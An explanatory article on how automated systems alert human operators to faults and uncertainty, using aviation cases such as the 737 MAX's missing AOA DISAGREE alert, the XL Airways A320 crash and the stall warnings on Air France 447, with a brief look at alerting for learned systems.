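# How automation tells its human operators that it is uncertain, degraded or failing

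## What an alert has to do

An alert is any signal by which an automated system tells a person that something is abnormal. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, industrial control rooms, partly automated cars and airliners all produce alerts. In most of these settings, a machine does the routine work while a person supervises and steps in when the machine fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. This depends on the person finding out in time and knowing what to do. Aviation supplies much of the evidence on how alerts go wrong, because investigators publish detailed accident reports and regulators publish the standards that alerts must meet. The same problem now arises with learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car and language models that answer medical questions.

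### From fault to response

Alerting has four steps. The system detects a fault, applies rules to determine whether to announce it and delivers a message, and then a person acts. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, describes most of this process. It covers a sensor and a condition that triggers the alert, processing that assigns a level of urgency, and a presentation through light, sound or touch. Engineers have usually decided what the system will announce years earlier, when they set the threshold and chose which conditions deserved an alert.

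An alerting system can fail at detection, when its sensors miss the hazard. *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, by the NASA researcher Randall Mumaw, reviewed 46 airline accidents and major incidents and found that older ground proximity warning systems sometimes did not detect the terrain an aircraft was approaching. Later versions also compare the aircraft's position with a database of terrain heights, which gives an earlier alert.

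Even when a sensor supplies the right value, the system may have no alert for it. Boeing's early jets displayed airspeed on a dial but gave no alert when it fell too low. The 747-400 of 1989 was the first Boeing to alert pilots to low airspeed with both a light and a sound. Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019), in *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, suspect that designers counted on pilots to watch the dial, though they know of no document that records this assumption. An alert's threshold can also be wrong. On Asiana flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, the target speed was 137 knots. The low-airspeed alert got the pilot's attention, but it began at 114 knots, when the aircraft was about 120 feet above the runway and had no room to recover.

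An alert fails when the crew cannot tell what it means. On the 737, a horn without an accompanying light warned that cabin pressure was falling, and crews could confuse it with the alert for an aircraft wrongly set up for take-off. A light to help crews distinguish the two arrived only in 2011, six years after the accident that prompted it.

A person can receive an alert and still respond wrongly, as happened in some accidents in which an airliner rolled too far to one side. The spoken alert "bank angle" names the hazard but not how to correct it, and in four of the cases that Mumaw and colleagues examined, the pilot rolled the aircraft further from level. Boeing has since developed an additional alert, standard on the 737 MAX, that uses a voice and an arrow to tell the pilot which way to roll.

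Those four cases belong to a set of 28 accidents and serious incidents in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's energy (roughly, its speed and height) or its attitude. Mumaw and colleagues divided the pilot's part of the chain into five smaller steps: noticing the alert, understanding it, choosing an action, ranking that action against other tasks, and carrying it out. They counted 52 hazards for which some part of the chain failed. Seventeen had no effective alert, and for another 10 the pilots did not notice the alert. Pilots misunderstood the alert in 4 cases, chose the wrong action in 16, and attempted the right action but performed it badly in 5. Half of the unnoticed alerts were loud, repeated ground proximity alerts that sounded for seven seconds or more while the pilot kept the nose down. In 20 of the 28 events, the earliest failure was that the crew never became aware of a hazard.

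These counts show where the chain breaks in accidents, but not how often it breaks, because there are no public figures on the alerts that pilots handle well. Pilots' reports of less serious events describe similar problems. *Flight Deck Crew Alerting*, an analysis of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, lists absent alerts, missed alerts, alerts that crews could not tell apart, and trouble with the logic that withholds alerts in some phases of flight. These problems led to deviations from the assigned height or heading and to abandoned take-offs.

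### Three things to announce

One purpose of an alert is to show that a particular reading, label or answer may be wrong even though the system still works, so the operator needs to check or disregard it. Some aircraft handle this poorly. They compare three airspeed sensors, discard the one that differs and keep displaying the value the other two agree on, even though that value can be wrong. Mumaw and colleagues want doubtful readings to look different on the display, and suggest that it might make sense to show crews that the sensors disagree.

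A system may also lose only some of its functions. Many modern airliners have envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude whatever the pilot does with the controls. According to the FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), stall accidents in these aircraft typically happen after the protection has failed, when the pilot has to fly in a degraded mode. The aircraft still responds to the controls, but the alert has to get the pilot to stop relying on the protection for the rest of the flight.

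An alert is most urgent when control is about to return to the person, or has just done so. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot may have only seconds to take the controls. In a car, the equivalent signal is a takeover request. An explanation of the cause can wait. Under the FAA guidance, an autopilot-disconnect alert may come without a checklist, because the response is part of basic flying skill. But the pilot must notice the signal. In one of the 28 events, a 737-300's autothrottle, which sets engine power, disengaged with only a visual cue, and the pilot missed it.

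One fault can require all of these announcements at once. If airspeed data go bad, the displayed speed is doubtful, and the protection software may stop working and the autopilot may disconnect because neither has a valid speed.

### Warning, caution, advisory

Designers grade alerts so that a pilot can quickly tell how fast to react. In US airliners, the grade depends on how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond to it.

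| Grade | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | At once | Red | Autopilot disconnect, approaching stall, ground proximity |
| Caution | At once | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | Low airspeed, unreliable airspeed, autothrottle disconnect |
| Advisory | Yes, but not at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green | Airspeed mismatch on some Boeings of the mid-1990s |

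Assigning a hazard to an alert grade is a judgement that can change. Boeing introduced the airspeed mismatch message as a text-only advisory, and by 1997 had moved to a caution with a light and a tone.

The grades have legal force under 14 CFR 25.1322, the US regulation on alerts in large airliners. The previous version, from 1977, prescribed coloured lights. The FAA replaced it because it considered newer systems, which combine text, sound and vibration, better at alerting crews and helping them decide. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) gives the current text, in force since 3 January 2011. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and work out the right action, if there is one. It must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable operating conditions, including when several alerts occur together. Warnings and cautions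 must reach the crew through at least two senses. Every alert must disappear once its condition has ended.

Under the FAA guidance, only one sound should play at a time where possible, and a more urgent alert must interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response. Some warnings, such as those for windshear or rising ground, are too urgent for pilots to hear a general alarm and then check a message panel, so each should have its own voice or tone and its own visual signal directly in front of both pilots. A spoken message should still make sense if the pilot misses a word, so the guidance advises against starting one with "don't". Designers should withhold an alert when the distraction would be more dangerous than the fault, for instance at certain moments of take-off.

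The regulation also requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. The FAA defines a false alert as one caused by a failure in the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert as one that a system produces while working normally, when the crew does not need it. Crews must be able to suppress the attention-getting part of a false alert that interferes with safe flying, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they operate it by reflex.

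The regulation has two gaps. First, it governs how alerts behave but leaves other rules to specify which hazards need one. Mumaw and colleagues found that, as of 2019, the FAA had no specific requirement for some basic hazards, so manufacturers had chosen the alert grade for low airspeed and others themselves. Second, a new version of an old aircraft can often keep the standards that applied to the original. The 737 Next Generation entered service in 1998 with a purely visual low-airspeed indication, nine years after the 747-400 had added sound. Boeing offered an optional spoken alert in 2010.

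### Stalls and the sensors behind the alerts

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical value, typically about 15 degrees, beyond which the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and lift falls away. Transport Canada's *Advisory Circular (AC) No. 700-031* defines this loss of lift as a stall. It has nothing to do with the engines stopping. The angle of attack also differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that is level but sinking fast can have a very large angle of attack because the air meets the wing from below. To recover from a stall, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack, normally by lowering the nose, and the FAA ranks this above every other action.

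Airliners commonly measure angle of attack with small vanes on the sides of the fuselage. Each vane pivots freely to line up with the passing air, and a sensor reads its position. Other computers use this reading, so one wrong reading can set off several alerts at once. This happened on both 737 MAX flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

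Airspeed comes from a comparison of pressures, which the FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of its handbook for pilots, explains. A pitot probe is a tube that faces forward and catches the oncoming air. The pressure inside it is the ordinary pressure of the atmosphere plus the extra pressure due to motion. Small holes in the side of the aircraft, the static ports, pick up the atmospheric pressure alone, and subtraction leaves the part due to motion. At low speeds the relation is

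p(total) − p(static) = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed of the aircraft through it. If ice blocks the probe, the pressure inside no longer follows the aircraft's speed and the computed airspeed is wrong, which is how the trouble on Air France flight 447 began in 2009.

As the angle of attack nears the critical value, many airliners activate a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column so that pilots both feel and hear the warning. Boeing's jets have had one since the earliest 737s. Pilots seldom fail to notice it, but they do not always respond correctly. Mumaw and colleagues studied 28 events, 16 of which involved an actual or approaching stall. In nine of those 16, the crew chose the wrong action, which the researchers attribute largely to training.

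### Rule-based and learned systems

A stick shaker is part of a rule-based system, in which engineers wrote down the condition that sets it off. They can do the same for other faults because they can list them in advance. The NTSB describes two of the standard methods. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each possible failure and work out its consequences. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a dangerous condition and trace it back to the failures that could cause it. The lists may be incomplete, but every fault on them can have its own check, threshold and message. This works only partly for a learned system. Engineers can still write rules to detect a dead camera or an overheated processor. But the system's behaviour comes from numerical values fitted to examples during training, and it can mistake a white lorry for open sky without any component breaking or any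 written condition being met. An alert for that kind of error has to be based on an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong. The estimate is useful only if it matches the actual frequency of errors, which researchers call calibration. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore treats "learning assurance" as a separate subject in its guidance on machine learning for aircraft.

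## Detecting a fault by comparing sensors: the missing disagree alert on the 737 MAX

A computer can detect only some faults by testing a single sensor. On the 737 MAX, the unit that processes air data rejects an angle-of-attack vane if its electrical output is zero or out of range, or if its angle lies beyond the stops that limit its movement. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) describes these tests in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). They catch faults such as a lost signal but miss a vane that sends a normal signal and gives the wrong angle. To catch that, the computer needs other evidence, usually from a second sensor that measures the same quantity.

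### What a comparison can reveal

If two sensors that should agree do not, at least one is wrong. A system with only two can therefore report a fault, but it cannot safely choose between the readings because the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. With three sensors, a computer can vote, either discarding the reading that differs from the other two or using the middle value, and keep working without the pilots' help. Some aircraft do this with airspeed. The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes, and the 737 has two.

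The 737's disagree alert for these vanes is a text message, AOA DISAGREE, on both pilots' main displays. It appears in flight when

|α(left) − α(right)| > 10° for more than 10 seconds without a break

where α is the angle of attack from each vane. Both limits reduce false alarms, because two healthy vanes on opposite sides of the nose can differ for a moment in a gust or when the aircraft slips sideways. The price is that an error of 8 degrees never triggers the alert, and a larger error goes unannounced for the first ten seconds. The alert also stays silent if both vanes are wrong by the same amount.

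In both MAX crashes, the two sensors disagreed by far more than the threshold. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left sensor was off by 21 degrees, so the two readings were about 20 degrees apart. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second while the right one peaked at 15.3. The gap of 59 degrees was still about 49 near the end of the flight. Neither aircraft had a working disagree alert, which would have appeared on both flights.

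### From one wrong vane to two crashes

The false readings were dangerous mainly because of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. When the angle is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version relied on one vane, so a single false reading could trigger it, and it could activate repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, records that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one vane or that it could activate repeatedly.

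Boeing had tested how pilots would cope if MCAS activated wrongly. In a simulator, a typical pilot reacted in about four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in certification means an expected loss of life, usually along with the aircraft. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 and later told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

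On Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Ethiopian flight lasted about six minutes. The table gives the main events from the EAIB's reconstruction and adds the point when a working disagree alert would have appeared.

| Time (UTC) | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the two angle-of-attack readings separate and the left stick shaker starts |
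| about 05:38:55 | *A working disagree alert would have appeared* |
| 05:38:56 | The captain makes the first of three attempts to engage the autopilot |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages, for 32 seconds |
| 05:39:45 | The captain calls for the flaps to come up |
| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again |
| about 05:40:38 | The crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser |
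| by 05:43:11 | The crew have restored the power |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS moves the stabiliser again |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends |

The first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower numbers push the nose down. The captain was then pulling on the control column with about 90 pounds of force. After the second activation, the first officer twice suggested cutting the power to the stabiliser, and the captain agreed. With the power off, a third MCAS command had no effect, but the stabiliser was left at 2.3, still well towards nose-down. When the first officer tried to move it by hand, he reported that this was not working. The two pilots pulled together for much of the next two and a half minutes. They then restored the power and used the electric trim switches to make two brief nose-up corrections to the stabiliser. About five seconds later,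 MCAS activated for the last time. The aircraft dived into a field, and all 157 people on board died.

### How the alert stopped working

Boeing introduced the disagree alert on the 737 Next Generation in 2006 at customers' request, and intended it to be standard on the MAX as well. A separate dial, which displays the angle of attack, was optional. Fewer than 20 per cent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial. On the rest, the disagree alert did not work because the software displayed it only if the dial was present.

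That link was added, removed and restored during development. The House committee traced these changes through records from Boeing and its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace. A joint review in January 2014 produced a requirement that the alert depend on the dial. In June, Collins noticed that the high-level requirements included no such link and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that the alert should not depend on the dial, and Collins followed this instruction in the software it delivered in January and April 2015.

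In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault. The software could show the disagree alert together with the "fail flag", which appears when a vane supplies no valid data and a comparison is therefore meaningless. Collins fixed this on 14 July by making the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the alert. This removed the meaningless alerts, but it also removed the valid ones on aircraft without the dial. Boeing retested the software, found that the fail-flag problem was solved, and closed the report on 29 July. Nobody at Boeing appears to have noticed that the fix had undone the decision of the previous November.

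In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered airline service, Boeing found during tests that the alert was missing. Its engineers judged that the absence did not affect safety and postponed the fix until the next planned software update, in 2020, when Boeing expected the larger 737-10 to enter service. A Boeing employee authorised to approve work on the FAA's behalf agreed. Boeing later said that several experts had found the existing function "acceptable" until the update, and that senior leaders had not taken part in the review (Aviation Today, 2019).

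Boeing did not tell pilots about the missing alert. In October 2017 an employee argued for a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less formal notice to airlines, because Boeing did not consider the alert a safety matter and had no crew procedure for its absence. Boeing drafted that notice but never sent it. In August 2018, a year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a flight manual that still described and pictured a working alert. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft, so about 200 were flying without the alert.

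After that crash, Boeing briefed the FAA and moved the correction to an earlier date. The FAA approved the new software on 25 February 2019, thirteen days before the Ethiopian crash. Boeing delivered one aircraft with it before the FAA grounded the fleet.

### Supplementary information or a safety alert

Boeing and the FAA have held that the disagree alert is not critical to safety. Boeing argues that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude, heading, vertical speed and engine thrust. Close to a stall, they also have the stick shaker and a marker on the display that shows how far they can raise the nose. The disagree alert only supplements these indications, and Boeing never designed it to prompt a particular action. An FAA review board concluded in February 2019 that the missing alert did not create an unsafe condition.

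One weakness of this argument is that several primary indications depend on the vanes. The air data computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, and other computers use it to operate the stick shaker and position the pitch marker. On the Ethiopian flight, the false reading from the left vane corrupted all four of these on the captain's side. The disagree alert was supplementary in that it gave no flying instruction, but it would have pointed to the common source of the errors. Boeing itself told the committee that the alert would help crews understand what they saw after an undetected sensor failure.

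The claim that the alert prompted no action also partly reflects Boeing's own checklist. At the time of the crashes, the AOA DISAGREE procedure listed possible airspeed and altitude errors and related alerts, but gave pilots no steps to take. According to the EAIB, Boeing revised the procedure before the MAX returned to service in 2020, and it now directs pilots to the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

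The House committee criticized Boeing for knowingly continuing to deliver aircraft that did not match the certified design and for leaving airlines, pilots and the FAA uninformed. It did not claim that the missing alert caused the crashes. It accepted that the alert might not meet Boeing's and the FAA's definition of a critical safety item, and that Boeing's conduct "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft". The FAA's acting head told the committee in 2019 that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX, whether or not safety rules required one.

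Indonesia's investigators went further, FlightGlobal reports, concluding that the missing message could contribute to crews "being denied valid information about abnormal conditions" and to a significant loss of awareness. In its safety judgement, Boeing considered the value of the alert when it appeared, but its absence can also mislead crews who wrongly believe it is working. A pilot whose manual describes the alert may take its absence as evidence that the vanes agree, whereas one who knows it is missing can check for the fault in another way.

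### What a working alert could have changed

For the Ethiopian crew, the alert would have appeared about 65 seconds before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. This was just before the captain first tried to engage the autopilot and about six seconds before he asked, "what's going on?" In November 2018, a Boeing bulletin had cautioned pilots that false angle-of-attack data could drive the nose down. It listed AOA DISAGREE among the signs, but noted that the alert appeared only on aircraft with the optional dial. A crew who connected the alert with this warning might have left the flaps extended, which would have kept MCAS inactive.

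That would have required the pilots to reason beyond the checklist while also dealing with the stick shaker and other alerts. They also recognised the stabiliser problem quickly without the disagree alert, and probably cut the power within 40 seconds of the first activation. The message would not have solved their later difficulties, when they could not move the stabiliser by hand and their speed kept rising. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants in the investigation believed pilot performance played an even larger part than the design. The alert could have improved the crew's understanding at a useful moment on this flight, but there is little basis for saying that it would have saved the aircraft.

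The aircraft did alert the crew to a related fault. The left vane had lost its heating, and four seconds after the readings diverged, a master caution for the anti-ice system came on, which the first officer called out. About four minutes after the fault began, the captain asked him to check the caution again, and the crew read out the "Left Alpha Vane" light on the overhead panel. The light identified the correct vane but indicated only a heater fault. The air data unit recorded the heating fault but continued to supply the false angle as valid data.

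The case is stronger for the mechanics who worked on the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed. On 28 October, technicians in Denpasar had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one from Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida. The replacement was wrong by 21 degrees, and the test after installation missed the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The displays showed airspeed and altitude disagreements caused by the faulty sensor, but not AOA DISAGREE. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the stabiliser motor, and the crew landed safely.

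The captain reported a problem to an engineer in Jakarta and made an entry in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Airspeed and altitude disagreements have several possible causes. An AOA DISAGREE message would have narrowed the search to the vanes, one of which technicians had replaced that day. It would also have given the mechanics, who had a night on the ground to work rather than the minutes the pilots had, a procedure to follow. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes separate fault-isolation steps for that message.

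Even this depended on the captain's report, and a captain who left out the stick shaker might have left out another message as well. The House committee counts the alert as the most important of at least three missed chances to find the bad sensor. The earlier two were Xtra's own testing and the installation test.

### When two wrong sensors outvote a right one

A third vane might have prevented both MAX accidents, because the computers could have discarded the one bad reading. But voting works only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that each of three vanes has a probability p of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

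3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With an illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 3 in 100 million, and the vote goes wrong only if the two failed vanes also give similar readings. If an event has a 1 in a million chance of disabling two vanes in the same way, it is more than 30 times as likely as two separate failures. Another vane of the same design helps little if the same event can disable it too. Shared causes of failure also weaken cross-checks between learned systems trained on similar data.

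A single cause disabled two sensors on an XL Airways Germany A320 on 27 November 2008. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the flight, leaving both vanes stuck at almost the same angle. The third still moved correctly. If two vanes are stuck at 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 15, the middle value is 4, and a system that discards the outlier loses the only correct reading.

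The crew were flying checks before the aircraft changed hands. At about 3,000 feet, near Perpignan, they slowed down to show that the envelope protection would prevent a stall. Two vanes were stuck, so the protection could not respond to the rising angle of attack. The crew did not know this, because agreement between the sensors had concealed the fault. The stall warning did sound, but they lost control during the recovery and all seven people on board died.

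### Checking each vane against the physics of flight

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes and stay off when they disagree. This protects the aircraft from one false reading, but the crew cannot tell from the comparison which vane is wrong. For the 737-10, Boeing has added a further check, the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that test each vane against the way a working vane should behave. US law calls the system "synthetic", which might suggest a third angle of attack computed from other data, but Boeing's description is of checks on the existing vanes.

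Boeing gives three examples. As the aircraft lifts off, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle. Once the aircraft has gained speed, the vane should settle near zero. If a vane jumps to a very high angle and its heater current disappears, a bird or other object has probably struck it. When a vane fails a test, the software either blocks its data or substitutes a default value so that the error does not reach other systems. The pilots see AOA FAIL with the failed side, left or right, so they no longer need a long checklist to work out which vane is wrong.

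The sensor faults in both MAX accidents are of the kinds these tests can detect. The Ethiopian vane jumped to 74.5 degrees and lost its heating at about the same time, which is the pattern in the third test, whatever caused the damage. The Lion Air sensor had a constant error of 21 degrees, so it could not have settled near zero and should have failed the second test. Because these monitors test each vane separately, they can also catch two that fail together. But they can catch a fault only if it appears when a test can reveal it. The XL Airways vanes froze after take-off, so a check at lift-off would have passed them.

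Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 Next Generation and the MAX and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past vane failure they found. This is good evidence that the monitors catch known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. Boeing also added a switch that lets pilots silence a false stick shaker if bad data gets past the monitors. Canada's regulator had required one because the shaker's noise and vibration make it harder to fly safely.

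Congress made the changes mandatory in a law passed in December 2022. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the law requires each MAX to have the enhanced system and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. Boeing must pay for the changes under the FAA's guidance to US airlines, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

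The deadlines were counted from 20 October 2026, when the FAA certified the 737-10. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that newly built MAX aircraft must have the changes from October 2027 and those already in service by October 2029. Until an airline installs the changes, its crews have the original AOA DISAGREE message, which now works whether or not the aircraft has the optional dial.

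## Stall warnings that misled the crew: Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft's computers registered bad airspeed data within about two seconds. Less than four and a half minutes later, flight 447 hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs those minutes from recorders that searchers found 23 months after the crash. The icing was brief, and the left-hand display showed a false speed for 29 seconds and the standby instrument for 54. In a simulation of the first 50 seconds without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but changed little in height or pitch.

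### Many consequences and no cause

The captain had left to rest at about 2:02 (all times are UTC). The copilot in the right seat was flying, and the more experienced copilot, in the left seat, was monitoring.

The A330's flight control computers vote on the speeds from three pitot probes. If they have already rejected one speed and the other two disagree, they reject those as well. They also check whether the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, which can happen when several probes ice up together. Voting fails when probes share a fault in this way, but the computers detected the problem at 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The flight control software changed from "normal law", which includes envelope protection against stalls, to "alternate law", which does not. The autothrust disconnected a few seconds later.

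Messages about these losses appeared on the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM), a central screen that ranks messages by priority, displays them on seven lines and proposes actions for most failures. The pilots could read that the autopilot and autothrust were off and that they had lost protections, but not that the computers had rejected the airspeed data. Several systems had detected the problem, but each generated a message only about its own loss of function. The list also changed quickly as messages of different priority arrived. One line gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. The BEA thinks this could lead a crew to fear flying too fast and therefore to raise the nose.

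The pilots noticed the symptom, and at 2:10:16 the left-seat pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". Airbus's procedure for this was to switch off the automatic systems, then hold a set nose angle and engine power, which keeps the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Neither pilot called for it. The BEA examined 13 other airspeed losses on A330s and A340s and found no sign that any of those crews had applied the procedure either. The Air France copilots had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but in a scenario without ECAM messages. On the flight, the left-seat pilot was reading out a string of these messages in no clear order. His colleague pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

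A tone that signals a departure from the selected altitude added to the confusion. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed the illuminated "master caution" button, possibly to stop the tone. The unlit button beside it would have stopped the tone.

### Flight director bars that returned on their own

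The flight director is a pair of green bars in the centre of each pilot's main display. They show which way to move the controls to follow a target, such as a chosen altitude. To calculate them, the A330 needs valid data from at least two of its three air data computers. Several times, the bars vanished when the ice left the aircraft without that data, then came back once two sources had agreed for about a second. The autopilot and autothrust, by contrast, stay off until a pilot presses a button. Under the unreliable-airspeed procedure, pilots should also switch off the flight director, but this crew never did.

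The BEA argues that the flight director's bars gained credibility by disappearing and returning, because a pilot who sees them vanish when the data are bad can reasonably assume that the data are good whenever the bars are visible. But the computers check only whether two speeds agree, and two iced probes can give wrong speeds that agree. In two of the 13 other incidents, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while this was happening.

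Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. When they reappeared at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual climb rate, and from 2:10:47 it was 1,400 feet per minute. Only a small line of text on the display showed the change, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51, the horizontal bar was guiding the pilots to raise the nose slightly, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The BEA considers it likely, though not certain, that the copilot tried to follow the bar.

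### Why crews had stopped believing the warning

The A330's stall warning consists of a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a cricket-like sound and a light that also comes on for many other warnings. On flight 447 it first sounded for about a second at 2:10:10, and again for less than half a second at 2:10:13. The left-seat pilot asked, "what is that?"

Ice had probably cut this warning short. The warning sounds at an angle of attack that depends on the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound), because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies faster. When all three probes iced up, the calculated Mach numbers fell and the threshold rose to about 10 degrees. The BEA calculated that the warning should have continued for two more seconds and then sounded again between 2:10:17 and 2:10:19.

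Other crews had heard such fragments too, in nine of the 13 incidents. The BEA compared crew statements from 17 similar events and found that the crews had noticed the stall warning but were surprised by it, and that many considered it inconsistent with their situation. They had some reason to, because at Mach 0.8 the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, and in alternate law a gust can briefly close that gap. The warning then sounds as designed, but the aircraft is in no danger as long as its speed, attitude and thrust stay steady. A June 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude readings.

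Some crews did respond to the stall warning by descending, one of them by 3,500 feet. On a TAM flight in 2003, the pilots first pulled the nose up after losing their airspeed readings, then answered the stall warnings by pushing down so hard that the load on the aircraft briefly fell below zero. But most crews could have concluded that a short stall warning after an airspeed failure would pass by itself.

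The stall warning on flight 447 began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot flying set full thrust, which was part of the stall procedure at the time, but he kept raising the nose. The BEA offers several explanations. He may have mistaken the shaking of a stalling wing for a sign of excessive speed, a danger that pilots' theoretical training stressed. He may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, as is true in normal law. The crew also had no visual confirmation of the warning. The A330 does not display the angle of attack to pilots, and the mark on the speed scale that shows where a stall begins disappears when the flight control computers reject the air data. Laboratory studies that the BEA cites suggest that people under heavy workload favour what they see over what they hear when the two conflict.

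### The 60-knot rule

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and began to fall. The captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, and the stall warning stopped within seconds. The angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute.

A rule about valid data had silenced the stall warning. According to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary of its third interim report, the computers treat all three angle-of-attack values as invalid when the measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning compares the largest valid angle with the threshold, so it cannot sound if no angle is valid. Airbus included the rule because a vane needs enough airflow to line up properly, and a misaligned vane could set off spurious warnings.

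Flight 447 had plenty of air flowing past it. At the last recorded moment, close to the sea, the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and downward at almost the same speed, for a combined speed of about 150 knots, ignoring wind. But a pitot probe points forward, and in a deep stall much of the air comes from below, so the measured speed can be far too low. The table shows how the rule applied at each stage of the flight.

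| Situation | Measured airspeed | Angle-of-attack data | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cruise | Well above 60 knots | Valid, below the threshold | Silent |
| Entering the stall | Above 60 knots | Valid, above the threshold | Sounds |
| Deep stall, nose high | Below 60 knots | Invalid | Silent |
| Deep stall, nose lowered | Above 60 knots | Valid, still above the threshold | Sounds |
| Deep stall, nose raised again | Below 60 knots | Invalid | Silent |

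At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning came back. The warning restarted ten times after it first stopped. On at least two of those occasions he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which increased the angle, lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning. Raising the nose would therefore have seemed correct to anyone judging the controls by their effect on the alarm. Every valid angle-of-attack reading during this descent was at least 35 degrees.

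This rule did not cause the stall, and the crew had already failed to respond to almost a minute of continuous warning. The BEA believes it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned, but says the warning's repeated starts and stops made the situation harder for him to analyse. He arrived just as the warning stopped, which removed the clearest clue to the stall. The copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had "tried everything".

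### What silence can mean

The table contains the same entry, "silent", for a safe cruise and for a deep stall. An alert can be silent for three reasons:

- The detector is working and has found nothing wrong.
- The detector lacks data that it can use, so it cannot tell.
- The detector or the alert has failed, and the system has not registered this.

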